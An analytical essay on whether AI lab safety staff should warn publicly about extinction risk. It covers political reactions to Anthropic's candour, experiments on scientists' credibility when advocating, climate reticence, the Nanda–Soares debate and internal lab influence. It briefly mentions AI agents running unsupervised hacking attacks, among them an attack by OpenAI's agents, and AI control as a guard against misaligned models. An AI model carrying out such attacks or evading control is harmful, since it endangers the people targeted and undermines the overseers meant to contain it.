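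In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, responded to Anthropic employees who had publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. He thought they were sincere, which he found worse than insincerity. He called their rhetoric "deranged" because they said their company was building something that might kill everyone and then carried on building it.

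Newport argued that the danger came from one narrow kind of AI agent. An agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Most agents are harmless, he said, but the ones behind that summer's hacking attacks had tools for breaking into computers, a model without its usual safeguards, and few checks on their actions, and they ran for days without supervision. He thought companies could stop developing such agents with almost no loss of revenue. He guessed that they continued because of a quasi-religious belief that these agents would lead to superintelligence, which would either save the world or destroy it.

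This is nearly the opposite of the accusation of marketing, since Newport thought the companies were acting against their commercial interests. It also resembles Amodei's own complaint about prophets. Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, so he disagrees with the employees about both the size of the danger and what to do about it.

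Newport's claim about revenue seems doubtful, at least for agents that work alone for long periods. Clark had praised Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 for that kind of work in 2025, and customers want it. But Newport was right that the employees had not explained why they kept doing their work.

### What candour cost Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied to Clark's post on X about the speech. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

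The speech probably prompted this attack without being its main cause. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, wrote that frustration had been building for months, and Sacks's post was largely about state laws. Amodei had already faced similar accusations. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that he had angrily rejected the label "doomer" in an interview and denied wanting to control the industry. Sacks could still have made most of his complaint if Clark had kept his fears to himself while Anthropic lobbied for the same laws.

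Anthropic responded to Sacks's attack by stressing how much it agreed with the administration. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the government in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei rejected the accusation and aligned himself with Vice-President JD Vance. 404 Media summed up Anthropic's message as a promise that its AI was not "woke". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

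Anthropic's leaders still spoke out. In January Amodei criticised American policymakers who denied that AI carried any risks. He wrote that many people had told him to stop opposing government policy in public because it might hurt the company. He said Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been publicly disagreeing with the government.

That is good evidence that candour did not scare off investors, but little evidence about Anthropic's influence in Washington, where the record is mixed. By June Amodei was thanking the administration for an executive order that went some way towards a larger government role in AI. Anthropic had evidently not made its cause hopeless, although the new cyber risks may have persuaded officials more than anything its leaders said.

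Anthropic also quarrelled with the Pentagon, for different reasons. Transformer noted in January that the company did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapon targeting or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted it to drop those restrictions before agreeing to a $200 million contract. A company that had never mentioned extinction could have had the same dispute, so whatever Anthropic lost did not result from speaking openly about catastrophic risk. Ill feeling from the first quarrel may have made this one harder to settle, but that is speculation.

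A clearer case came in October 2026, when the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to ask how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and of not telling people how AI could defend them against the threats he described.

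Unlike Sacks, Moreno objected mainly to the warnings themselves. He quoted Amodei's 25% estimate of the risk, but also cited the researcher who had resigned and a safety researcher who still worked at Anthropic. An employee who speaks bluntly can therefore create political trouble for her chief executive as well as for herself, and he may be less willing to listen to her afterward.

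## Experiments on whether plain warnings cost the speaker credibility

Lab employees who soften their warnings often expect people to trust a calm expert more than an alarmed one. Climate scientists had the same worry long before, and social scientists have tested it in experiments since 2014. Most of these experiments found that scientists lose little or no credibility when they show fear or call for action, though advocating some policies or protesting in some ways does reduce it.

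### Climate scientists who take a side

During four years at the US National Academy of Sciences, John Kotcher saw how strongly scientists discouraged each other from anything that looked like advocacy. In the summer of 2014, he and his colleagues at George Mason University tested whether the public objects to scientists' advocacy. They surveyed 1,235 people, according to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*. Each person read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and one Facebook post by him, as a co-author explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The post came in six versions. The mildest reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million, while stronger ones called for specific measures, such as limits on emissions from coal power plants.

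Wilson's credibility hardly changed from one version to the next, and neither did that of scientists in general. He lost a little credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. Kotcher and colleagues published the results in 2017.

With about 200 readers per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation, so it may have missed a smaller loss of credibility. A Facebook post is also a mild form of advocacy. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reported that Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

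The nuclear result suggested that a speaker's credibility depends more on which policy he advocates than on whether he advocates one. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 2,453 American adults. In this experiment, Wilson wrote a newspaper article on one of four topics. He either described only the dangers or also made a proposal, which was either mild (usually to warn the public) or controversial (to regulate or compel people). Readers rated his credibility on an eight-point scale, and the average was 5.77. The table gives the change in rating from the version that described only the dangers.

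| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

*Statistically significant.

Only the proposal for compulsory flu shots reduced his credibility, and the drop of 0.38 still left him well above the middle of the scale. On climate change, the mild proposal made him more credible and the controversial one made no difference. The three gains are less certain than the loss because they only had to clear the usual significance threshold, and with eight comparisons, some could have cleared it by chance.

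Sticking to facts may not keep an employee from looking like an advocate. Beall and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought a scientist was trying to persuade them even when he only reported recent findings.

Unlike the research above, *Narratives of hope and concern?* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) tested whether a scientist loses credibility by admitting to being frightened. In the experiment, 882 Americans were shown a blog post by a fictional professor. In one version he wrote "I am extremely scared", which is close to what Jack Clark said at The Curve. In another he was confident, and in a third he expressed no feelings. His credibility on a seven-point scale averaged 5.01 when he was scared, 5.02 when he was confident and 4.86 when he was neutral. These differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the scared version compared with the neutral one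 runs from a loss of about 0.05 points to a gain of about 0.35, so any real loss from sounding scared is probably small.

Readers found the scared professor's post more emotionally intense than the neutral one (4.55 against 3.87), but they were no more worried about climate change afterwards and no more willing to do anything about it.

Joining a street protest is a harder test of a scientist's credibility than giving a plain warning. For *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore drilling, which was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. Some versions mentioned no individual scientist, while others said that a Dr Alex Fraser endorsed the protest or took part in it. His involvement did not lower trust in environmental scientists, and the data were 38 times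 as likely if it had no effect on trust as if it had one. His involvement also did not increase support for the protesters' cause or donations to climate groups.

The evidence about trust in Fraser himself is much weaker. The same ratio was only 1.85, which is barely evidence, and the comparison was between endorsing a protest and joining it. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that no version had a scientist who stayed out of politics.

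Thürmer and colleagues found that people judged activist scientists more harshly, in some respects, than other scientists. In their first study, 491 Americans read about two researchers, one who went to rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave public lectures and talked to the media. Readers thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In the second study, 636 people compared a scientist who had engaged in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. They again rated the activist lower, and this time they also trusted the activist's field less.

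Thürmer and colleagues planned their second study using an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, taken from the first. If people's preferences between the two scientists followed a bell curve, about 56 in 100 would rate the activist lower and 44 would rate the activist higher. Kotcher could easily have missed an effect that small, so the studies don't contradict each other much. Thürmer's design may also exaggerate the effect. Each reader saw both scientists, and people seldom make such a comparison in real life. The activist in the first study also said, "I don't see a strong divide between my research world and my activist world," and some readers may have objected to that remark more than to the rallies.

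Averages can also hide a political split. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey from before and after the 2017 March for Science, in which liberals' opinion of scientists improved and conservatives' worsened. An AI researcher who wants support from both parties would have reason to avoid a march like that, even if the average American didn't mind.

### What caution did to the forecasts

James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that his colleagues' restraint was dangerous because it kept the public from hearing about a possibly large rise in sea level, and that delay could put the rise beyond anyone's control. He wanted a panel of leading scientists to hear the evidence and quickly write a report in plain language.

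That year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration of ice flow into the sea, because scientists did not understand it well enough to quantify it. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but a planner who saw only the range would have taken 59 cm as roughly the worst case.

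Hansen instead gave an example in which melting ice sheets added 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and the amount doubled every decade, adding about 5 metres by 2095. Satellite measurements up to 2020 don't show ice loss doubling that fast, so his example now looks too alarming. But he was right that the 2007 range was too reassuring. The IPCC's 2021 report put the likely rise by 2100 at up to about a metre if emissions are very high, and did not rule out nearly 2 metres.

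Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, looked for a pattern in such errors by reviewing studies that compared earlier projections with what had happened since. The IPCC's 2001 report had implied that the sea would be rising by less than 2 mm a year, but satellites measured 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice had also shrunk faster than the models projected. Brysse and colleagues also found overestimates, but fewer. They concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", and suggested that the profession's norms of restraint and dispassion might be the reason.

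Their cases weren't a random sample of climate predictions, and other predictions don't all fit the pattern. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did after they adjusted for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. The IPCC's 1990 projection was somewhat too warm. So scientists seem to have understated some consequences of warming, especially where they understood the physics poorly, but not the warming itself.

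An underestimate also doesn't prove that anyone was holding back, because a scientist can sincerely expect too little. But public restraint may eventually affect what experts believe. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, argued that reticence is more than a matter of style. If each specialist lowers her estimate a little to avoid looking alarmist, her colleagues will take the lowered figures as the field's view and lower their own further. AI researchers could do the same with their estimates of catastrophe, and they would have trouble noticing because they have no equivalent of the satellite record to check those estimates against.

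### Experiments with warnings about AI

Experiments on AI warnings have mostly measured how a warning affects listeners' opinions, and less often how it affects their view of the speaker.

Some journalists feared that talk of extinction would distract people from more immediate problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, as a source of present harms, or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

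That is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI risks. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because their time is limited. The hours a parliamentary committee spends on superintelligence can't go to discrimination by hiring software, even if its members are worried about both.

Blunt arguments can also change minds, at least among people who come to hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk and debate about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described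 experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

The audience was already worried, and no control group heard a milder talk. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Still, if the title had made the speakers seem like cranks, newcomers should have been the most likely to react against it, and none of them lowered their estimates.

Subjects other than extinction may be better at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the strongest. But PauseAI's failure to recruit artists suggests that people who mobilise over a nearer harm may not go on to care about extinction. The study also predates the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which may have made extinction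 sound less remote.

A later test, run by the research firm Engagious in July and August 2026, combined the themes. Groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then discussing the attack by OpenAI's agents, and ending with future catastrophes. Engagious found that this order worked with all four groups. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect precisely, but the advice would let an employee mention catastrophe without opening with it, much as García Martínez did with British politicians.

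Two national polls that September, soon after several insiders had issued warnings, suggest how much restraint on AI the public would already accept. About two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither poll can show that the warnings caused these views. But if Beall's results carry over, an employee can ask for a slowdown without losing credibility, while asking for a permanent halt is riskier. Congressional staff reacted similarly when campaigners went from describing the danger to calling for a ban.

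### How far this applies to lab employees

Unlike Dr Wilson, who had nothing to sell, a lab employee usually owns shares in the company whose product she calls dangerous. Beall and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones, whom they suspected of seeking personal gain. They also cite a well-established finding that speakers gain trust when they seem to act against their own interests.

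If a lab employee says only that her company's AI is frighteningly powerful, listeners may hear an advertisement, as many did with Evan Hubinger's post. Her warning may become believable if she also demands something that would cost her money, such as a law that could block that AI. This is the opposite of the usual advice to scientists, who worry that a policy demand will make them look biased. A former employee who gave up her equity should be believed even more readily, although people may suspect her of holding a grudge.

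A safety researcher at a frontier lab is also more exposed to the charge of hypocrisy. Thürmer's readers made that charge against activists who had done nothing inconsistent, and van Eck and van der Meer mention research suggesting that climate scientists can lose credibility if people think they have a large carbon footprint. The safety researcher is more like a climate scientist who works for an oil company than one who flies too often, and she will have to explain why she stays.

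The fictional scientists also had an easier subject, because their field largely agrees about the basic facts, and nobody in the experiments contradicted them. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of extinction, so a listener who hears one of them call it likely may soon hear another call it nonsense. And the experiments measured people's reactions only once, right after they had read something, so the results don't show what people will think of someone who has been predicting disaster for ten years.

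The biggest gap in these experiments is that they sampled the general public, not the managers and colleagues whose trust an employee most needs to have influence inside a lab. Van Eck and van der Meer note that scientists may be more afraid of their colleagues' judgement than of the public's. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, also separates the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that other scientists will doubt one's objectivity.

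Hansen's career shows that a speaker can lose funding without losing the public's trust. In *Business As Usual Will Cause Catastrophic Sea Level Rise*, Hansen (2007) recalls that the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, and that it specifically criticised parts of the paper. A lab employee could likewise be right that speaking out would do her serious harm, even if every voter who heard her trusted her more.

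*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly gave AI experts one of four readings. These included a summary of alignment fears by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that did not mention extinction. The readings differed in author, tone and argument all at once, so the design can't show whether an expert loses colleagues' respect by speaking plainly.

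A better experiment would keep the warning the same and vary whether a current employee, a former employee or an academic gives it. Half the versions would add a request for regulation that would hurt the speaker's company. The experiment would need about 700 people for each of the six versions, or 4,200 in all, to detect an effect as small as the one Thürmer and colleagues planned for. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public, but frontier labs don't have enough managers, so the evidence on inside influence has to come from what has happened to particular people.

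## Keeping influence inside a lab: the 2025 exchange between Neel Nanda and Nate Soares

Few lab employees have publicly explained why they hold back. Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, did so in 2025 in the comments under a LessWrong post. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued with him there at length.

### What the post asked of lab employees

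In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Buteau and Bagiński (2025) addressed people who join a lab to make AI safer but think the AI race is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment. They argued that any such employee who would prefer a ban on AGI should say so in public, in words that outsiders can understand. They also wanted employees with some influence to press their lab to let staff say this without retaliation, and to tell the public if it refuses. They thought people outside the labs should praise employees who speak out and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and say nothing.

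The post did not call for resignations. An employee could say that she wants every lab to stop while still trying to win the race until they do. Buteau and Bagiński compared this to the Cold War, when the United States did not disarm on its own but many Americans made clear that they wanted an agreement.

They gave several reasons. Labs and governments can't coordinate on stopping unless they know that others want to stop too. Silence also helps people who mainly want an enjoyable, well-paid job hide that motive. And working at a lab gradually changes what a person believes or is willing to do. As the post conceded, this last danger doesn't depend on whether the employee speaks out, so it is really a reason not to join.

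Buteau also described anonymised conversations with friends about this. He would argue that it was hardly disloyal to ask for a rule that bound every company equally. The friend would agree with the logic but say that colleagues would react badly, and then that speaking might mean being fired. Much of this is ordinary fear, and the friend had no worked-out theory of why silence would do more good.

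One commenter worried that the proposed norm would push people to say things they did not believe. If employees can earn respect only by calling for a ban, some will call for one to fit in, and outsiders will learn less from such calls. Buteau and Bagiński replied that they were not trying to force anyone to support something they did not believe in.

### Nanda's case for holding back

Nanda did not intend to do what the post asked, and he began by rejecting its premise. He thought a ban might be nice in theory but was not "remotely politically tractable", and that governments would probably implement it badly. He also did not think alignment was so hard that every other plan was doomed. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one more likely to happen. So he wasn't being reticent on the post's main request, because he did not hold the belief it asked people to admit to.

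His next argument also applies to people who do want a ban. A public statement achieves nothing if nobody notices it, and if people do notice, the speaker will lose influence because some colleagues will be annoyed that it might cause trouble for the lab.

Nanda doubted that a statement, even one that people noticed, would do enough good to outweigh its downsides. Geoffrey Hinton was already warning about AI risk, and Nanda did not see what a handful of safety researchers would add while the heads of the labs stayed silent. He would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, asked the world to shut down every lab including their own. He thought that even if half of all safety staff did so, many of the others would sincerely disagree, and politicians would hear much the same mix of views as before.

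More than 1,200 lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list includes Nanda. But they asked the US government only to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Nanda's guess was about a far stronger demand, so the letter doesn't refute it.

Nanda also said he thinks large companies let an employee talk to journalists as long as they trust her not to cause an embarrassing headline. This makes it a repeated game, in which each side cooperates now to keep the other's cooperation later. If she embarrasses the company, she will get no more interviews. Any embarrassing remarks may also be cut before publication, because press offices often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and its makers want to keep interviewing the company's staff. Nanda thought that giving an interview without permission was a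 much bigger offence than posting something blunt that goes viral.

That is a plausible account of how companies behave, but it doesn't show that the permission is worth keeping. An interview is less useful for informing the public if the employee has to leave out what the public most needs to know.

Nanda did not expect a lab to fire someone for stating their beliefs, since that would risk creating a martyr, though he could imagine it firing an employee who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to say inflammatory things. He was more worried that senior figures would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. Asked how likely this was, he said it had surely happened to some extent already, because leaders at other labs would have noticed OpenAI's repeated losses of safety staff and its board's attempt to remove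 Sam Altman. If he is right, an employee who speaks out also reduces the influence of colleagues who never agreed to it.

Nanda therefore preferred to argue inside the company. An employee could circulate a memo, say what she thinks in company-wide channels, or share the most convincing examples of current AI behaving alarmingly. He expected even this to be extremely hard, but thought it would become easier as AI grew more frightening. It was not one of his top priorities.

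Nanda conceded that someone who watched his recent interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, probably the one with Rob Wiblin, and assumed he was speaking his mind fully might draw some incorrect conclusions. He found this downside of his approach sad, but thought it was worth accepting and hard to avoid without refusing to discuss such topics at all. Warning the audience at the start would partly remedy the problem. Nanda's comment warned the readers of one forum, but most people who watch the interview will never see it.

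### Soares's replies

Soares thought the feasibility of a ban mattered much less than Nanda supposed. He argued that when an employee who believes stopping would be better says so, she tells people how serious the situation is, even if nobody adopts the policy. In his experience, policymakers were confused about whether the race to superintelligence and its dangers were real. He thought lab staff contributed to that confusion by never saying that the world would be better off without the race. By keeping quiet because they expected the race to continue, they made a halt less likely.

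He also distinguished between a lab saying that there is a lot of risk and a lab asking the world to shut down every lab, including itself. Several elected officials had given him the impression that they noticed labs weren't asking for this. He most wanted to hear the request from Dario Amodei, but thought that researchers could make it easier for their leaders to say.

Soares suggested that researchers giving interviews add a friendly aside before or after the technical discussion, to the effect that the whole situation is crazy and stopping would be better. He did not want them to turn every interview into a protest. He compared the aside to *Carthago delenda est*, the demand that Carthage be destroyed, which the Roman senator Cato is said to have made at the end of his speeches, whatever their subject. He thought that without such an aside, interviews with alignment researchers leave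 listeners falsely reassured.

If the company then stopped her from giving interviews, Soares thought she would probably do more good elsewhere. Nobel laureates and lab heads were already saying that AI was extremely dangerous, and a company that would not let its own researcher agree with them was unlikely to listen to her when it mattered. By staying, she might be helping it with "alignmentwashing", the use of safety research to make a reckless project look responsible. If she left and said why, she could make news, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he left OpenAI.

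Nanda answered that different people in a large company make decisions for different reasons. The people who approve interviews are responsible for avoiding bad publicity, so their decisions reveal little about the engineers who train the models or the executives who decide what to do in a crisis. He added that an insider can learn who in the bureaucracy will listen to her.

Soares accepted this and proposed a way to find out more. A researcher who gets a warning for a mild remark could contest the warning and explain why AI risk differs from, say, the climate impact of data centres. If enough respected colleagues backed her, senior people would have to decide whether to allow such remarks. If they refused, they would show that the company had considered the question and still wanted employees to stay silent.

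This seems the most useful suggestion in the exchange, because it would produce evidence about whether employees have influence inside a lab instead of assuming that they do. A researcher who can't get permission for one sentence should lower her estimate of how much she could influence a product launch. But the test would use up some goodwill, and the company might avoid giving a clear answer.

They also disagreed about how much the labs depend on alignment researchers for their legitimacy. Soares thought that if all these researchers resigned over the race, policymakers would be much more likely to take notice. Nanda replied that a lab could easily present other staff as alignment researchers, since much ordinary work on AI products consists of getting models to do what people want. Most of the people doing that work, he said, don't think much about AGI safety and would not resign. He agreed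 that a mass resignation would have some impact as whistleblowing, though he was not sure how much.

Nanda and Soares ended the exchange closer to agreement than they began. Soares agreed that for a little-known researcher, a courageous attempt to change minds inside the lab was probably even better than a public statement. Nanda agreed that interviews were more of a problem, though only a small fraction of safety staff give them. That left them disagreeing mainly about the few researchers well known enough for the public to hear, including Nanda.

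### What other employees said

A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind had once agreed with Nanda but now sided with Soares. They had come to see fear of bad publicity as herd behavior, in which almost everyone watches what everyone else is watching for and very few act on their own beliefs. In their view, an insider who stays quiet to fit in achieves little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo.

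The same person described feeling "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly while at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind. For a time this employee hardly cared about keeping the OpenAI job, yet was still scared of losing it by making people angry. So at least some of the silence was not strategic. Nanda may not be in the same position, but the story gives any quiet employee a good reason to check whether she worked out her strategy before or after she became afraid.

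The former employee also claimed that advocates in Washington who had relied on quiet influence saw their approach "swept away" after ChatGPT changed what people could say. Another commenter pointed out that ChatGPT was a public demonstration of what AI could do, so the episode is better evidence that demonstrations influence people than that brave speech does.

Some current employees used the thread to state their own views. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who posts as leogao, repeated that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate not to. Many readers approved. Nanda thought Gao's statement was obviously reasonable but much weaker than what the post wanted, since even a firm opponent of any ban could agree with it. It is therefore a useful example for cautious employees of how to say something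 true and serious about the race without endorsing a law. Gao was still at OpenAI the following July, when he wrote beside his signature on the letter that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive. He had kept his job despite speaking bluntly, though he may have lost influence in ways outsiders can't see.

An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable went much further, calling the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". The employee was about 70% confident that a worldwide moratorium of a few decades would be an improvement, if governments had enough political support to impose it. The employee regularly said such things inside Anthropic with few social consequences, but did not expect the same at other labs. If many people at rival labs had felt the same way, this employee would probably have quit. They might feel that way without anyone knowing, which is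 the situation the post was trying to change.

Others sincerely disagreed. One OpenAI employee thought the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny, and felt good about speeding up the technology. Another commenter opposed any ban or pause but supported Gao for speaking his mind, and wanted every lab to have a culture in which employees could. A third agreed with Gao that racing to AGI was bad and had signed several open letters, but thought it might be better to save political support for a pause until there was stronger evidence of misalignment. One of the post's authors replied that signing a clear enough open letter counted as taking a public stance.

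### An example with fifty researchers

Nanda and Soares could both be right if a single statement does little good and many statements together do a lot. Suppose that 50 safety researchers all want every lab to stop, and that each cares only about reducing the risk to the world. Measure everything in points of reduced risk. These numbers are invented:

- Each researcher who speaks loses influence inside her lab that would have been worth 2 points.
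- When *n* researchers speak, they do *n*²/10 points of good between them by informing politicians and the public. The square is there because each voice makes the others more credible.

| Researchers who speak | Good done by speaking | Influence lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | −1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 250 | 100 | +150 |

A researcher who expects to speak out alone should keep quiet, because she would give up 2 points of good to gain 0.1. All 50 researchers can correctly reason this way and so miss a gain of 150 points. But after ten have spoken, an eleventh would add 2.1 points and lose only 2, so the rest have reason to follow.

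The result depends on squaring the number of speakers. If each speaker did the same amount of good however many others spoke, then speaking would be right for all of them or for none. If each added 0.1 points, 50 speakers would lose 100 points to gain 5. If each added 5 points, even the first would come out ahead. The researchers all want the same outcome and none of them gains by letting the others take the risk, unlike fishermen emptying a lake, who each profit from taking more than their share. The researchers only need to be confident that enough of the others will speak, which they could arrange by signing a statement that stays private until it has enough names.

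The same model can include Nanda's doubts. He thinks many safety staff don't want a halt. If only 15 of the 50 do, and all 15 speak, they gain 22.5 points and lose 30, so coordination doesn't help. He also fears that speaking out damages leaders' trust in the speaker's silent colleagues. If that raises the loss per speaker from 2 points to 6, then even if all 50 speak, they gain 250 points and lose 300.

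Soares guessed that 12 respected people in one lab would be enough to change what their colleagues felt able to say. By the table's figures, 12 speakers still produce a net loss of 9.6 points, but a thirteenth would do more good than harm by joining them. So his guess could be right even if the first 12 did more harm than good by themselves, provided that others followed.

The model treats all researchers as equally important, which they are not. It also assumes that their influence is worth something to begin with.

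### What safety staff have achieved from the inside

Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, described its work to Wiblin in December 2025. Gemini, the company's main model, has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, such as running fast, following instructions and speaking many languages. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly hurt its performance on another requirement, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah thinks safety advocates should treat AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and should show them exactly what to do and why it won't damage anything else. He said that his team had plenty of ideas and mainly needed people to implement them.

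Shah gave some examples of what safety work changes. Before each launch, the company tests whether the model will do things like incite violence or help write a suicide note, and it won't launch if the results are bad enough. It also uses filters outside the model, which are easier to update than the model itself. To prevent harm inside the company, Shah expects to rely on AI control, a set of methods for keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. He said company safety teams are probably the biggest force in making AI systems technically safe.

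This is real influence, though the account comes from someone who leads such a team. It is less clear that candour would threaten it. Nanda said that colleagues who work on capabilities don't keep track of whether a typical safety researcher has expressed opinions in public. An engineer deciding whether to accept a new filter presumably cares more about whether it slows Gemini down. Shah also said that the most useful outside research had been on control, by the non-profit Redwood Research. Its researchers could influence Google without working there, but they needed someone like Shah inside the company to take up their ideas.

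Nanda was more concerned about influence over senior leaders, and the best-documented attempt at this in his own company failed. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) recounts the several months that Alex Turner, a research scientist, spent trying to change a decision from the inside. He first wanted Google to stop selling services to American immigration agencies. He then tried to keep it from giving the Pentagon its AI without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

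He used nearly every internal method that Nanda had recommended, and some others:

- He emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, at the suggestion of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. None of them replied.
- He posted in an internal discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He understood that Google frowned on organising through large channels, so he noted who they were and wrote to them privately.
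- With some friends he collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop such a deal.
- He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and methods of oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, passed it to senior policy staff, and Turner says that it then went nowhere.

Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign, but it did, on terms that Turner considered even weaker than OpenAI's, and he resigned. He did persuade Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and he thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant.

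Turner's account is one-sided, and he warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. The contract concerned military use and surveillance, and a safety researcher has less standing on those subjects than on whether a model is aligned. He was also not a quiet insider, since The New York Times reported on the petition. Nanda could argue that a more discreet person who had built up trust over years might have done better. But 250 colleagues, a detailed proposal and a sympathetic chief scientist did not change a decision Google's leaders wanted to make.

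Hassabis had far more leverage than Turner when he sold DeepMind to Google. According to Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026), he sold it on the understanding that nothing like the Pentagon deal would happen.

In July 2023, OpenAI's safety staff won a commitment from the company of at least 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Many people understood this to be for the superalignment team, which was working out how to control superintelligence, and critics say the team never got its share. OpenAI later described the commitment as one to safety work more generally. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had focused on safety, left the company, followed by Jan Leike, who led the team, and a handful of others, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

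In these cases, safety staff got what they wanted when the company had to give up little, and lost when it had to give up a lot. One defender of working at a lab said more precisely that teams building more capable models hate it when a safety review delays a release, but mind much less if safety researchers take 5% of the computing power, and less still if those researchers work somewhere out of the way. Both sides can gain from such a deal, because 5% of a frontier lab's computing power is an enormous amount for research. A critic replied that safety teams that never slow anything down mostly provide good publicity. Which of them is right depends largely on whether the research succeeds, since a method that reliably aligned powerful AI would be worth far more than a few delayed launches.

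One exception to the pattern came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms knowing that the government might label it a supply-chain risk, which it then did. But the company's leaders made the decision to refuse, and no public evidence connects it to employees who had stayed quiet to preserve their influence.

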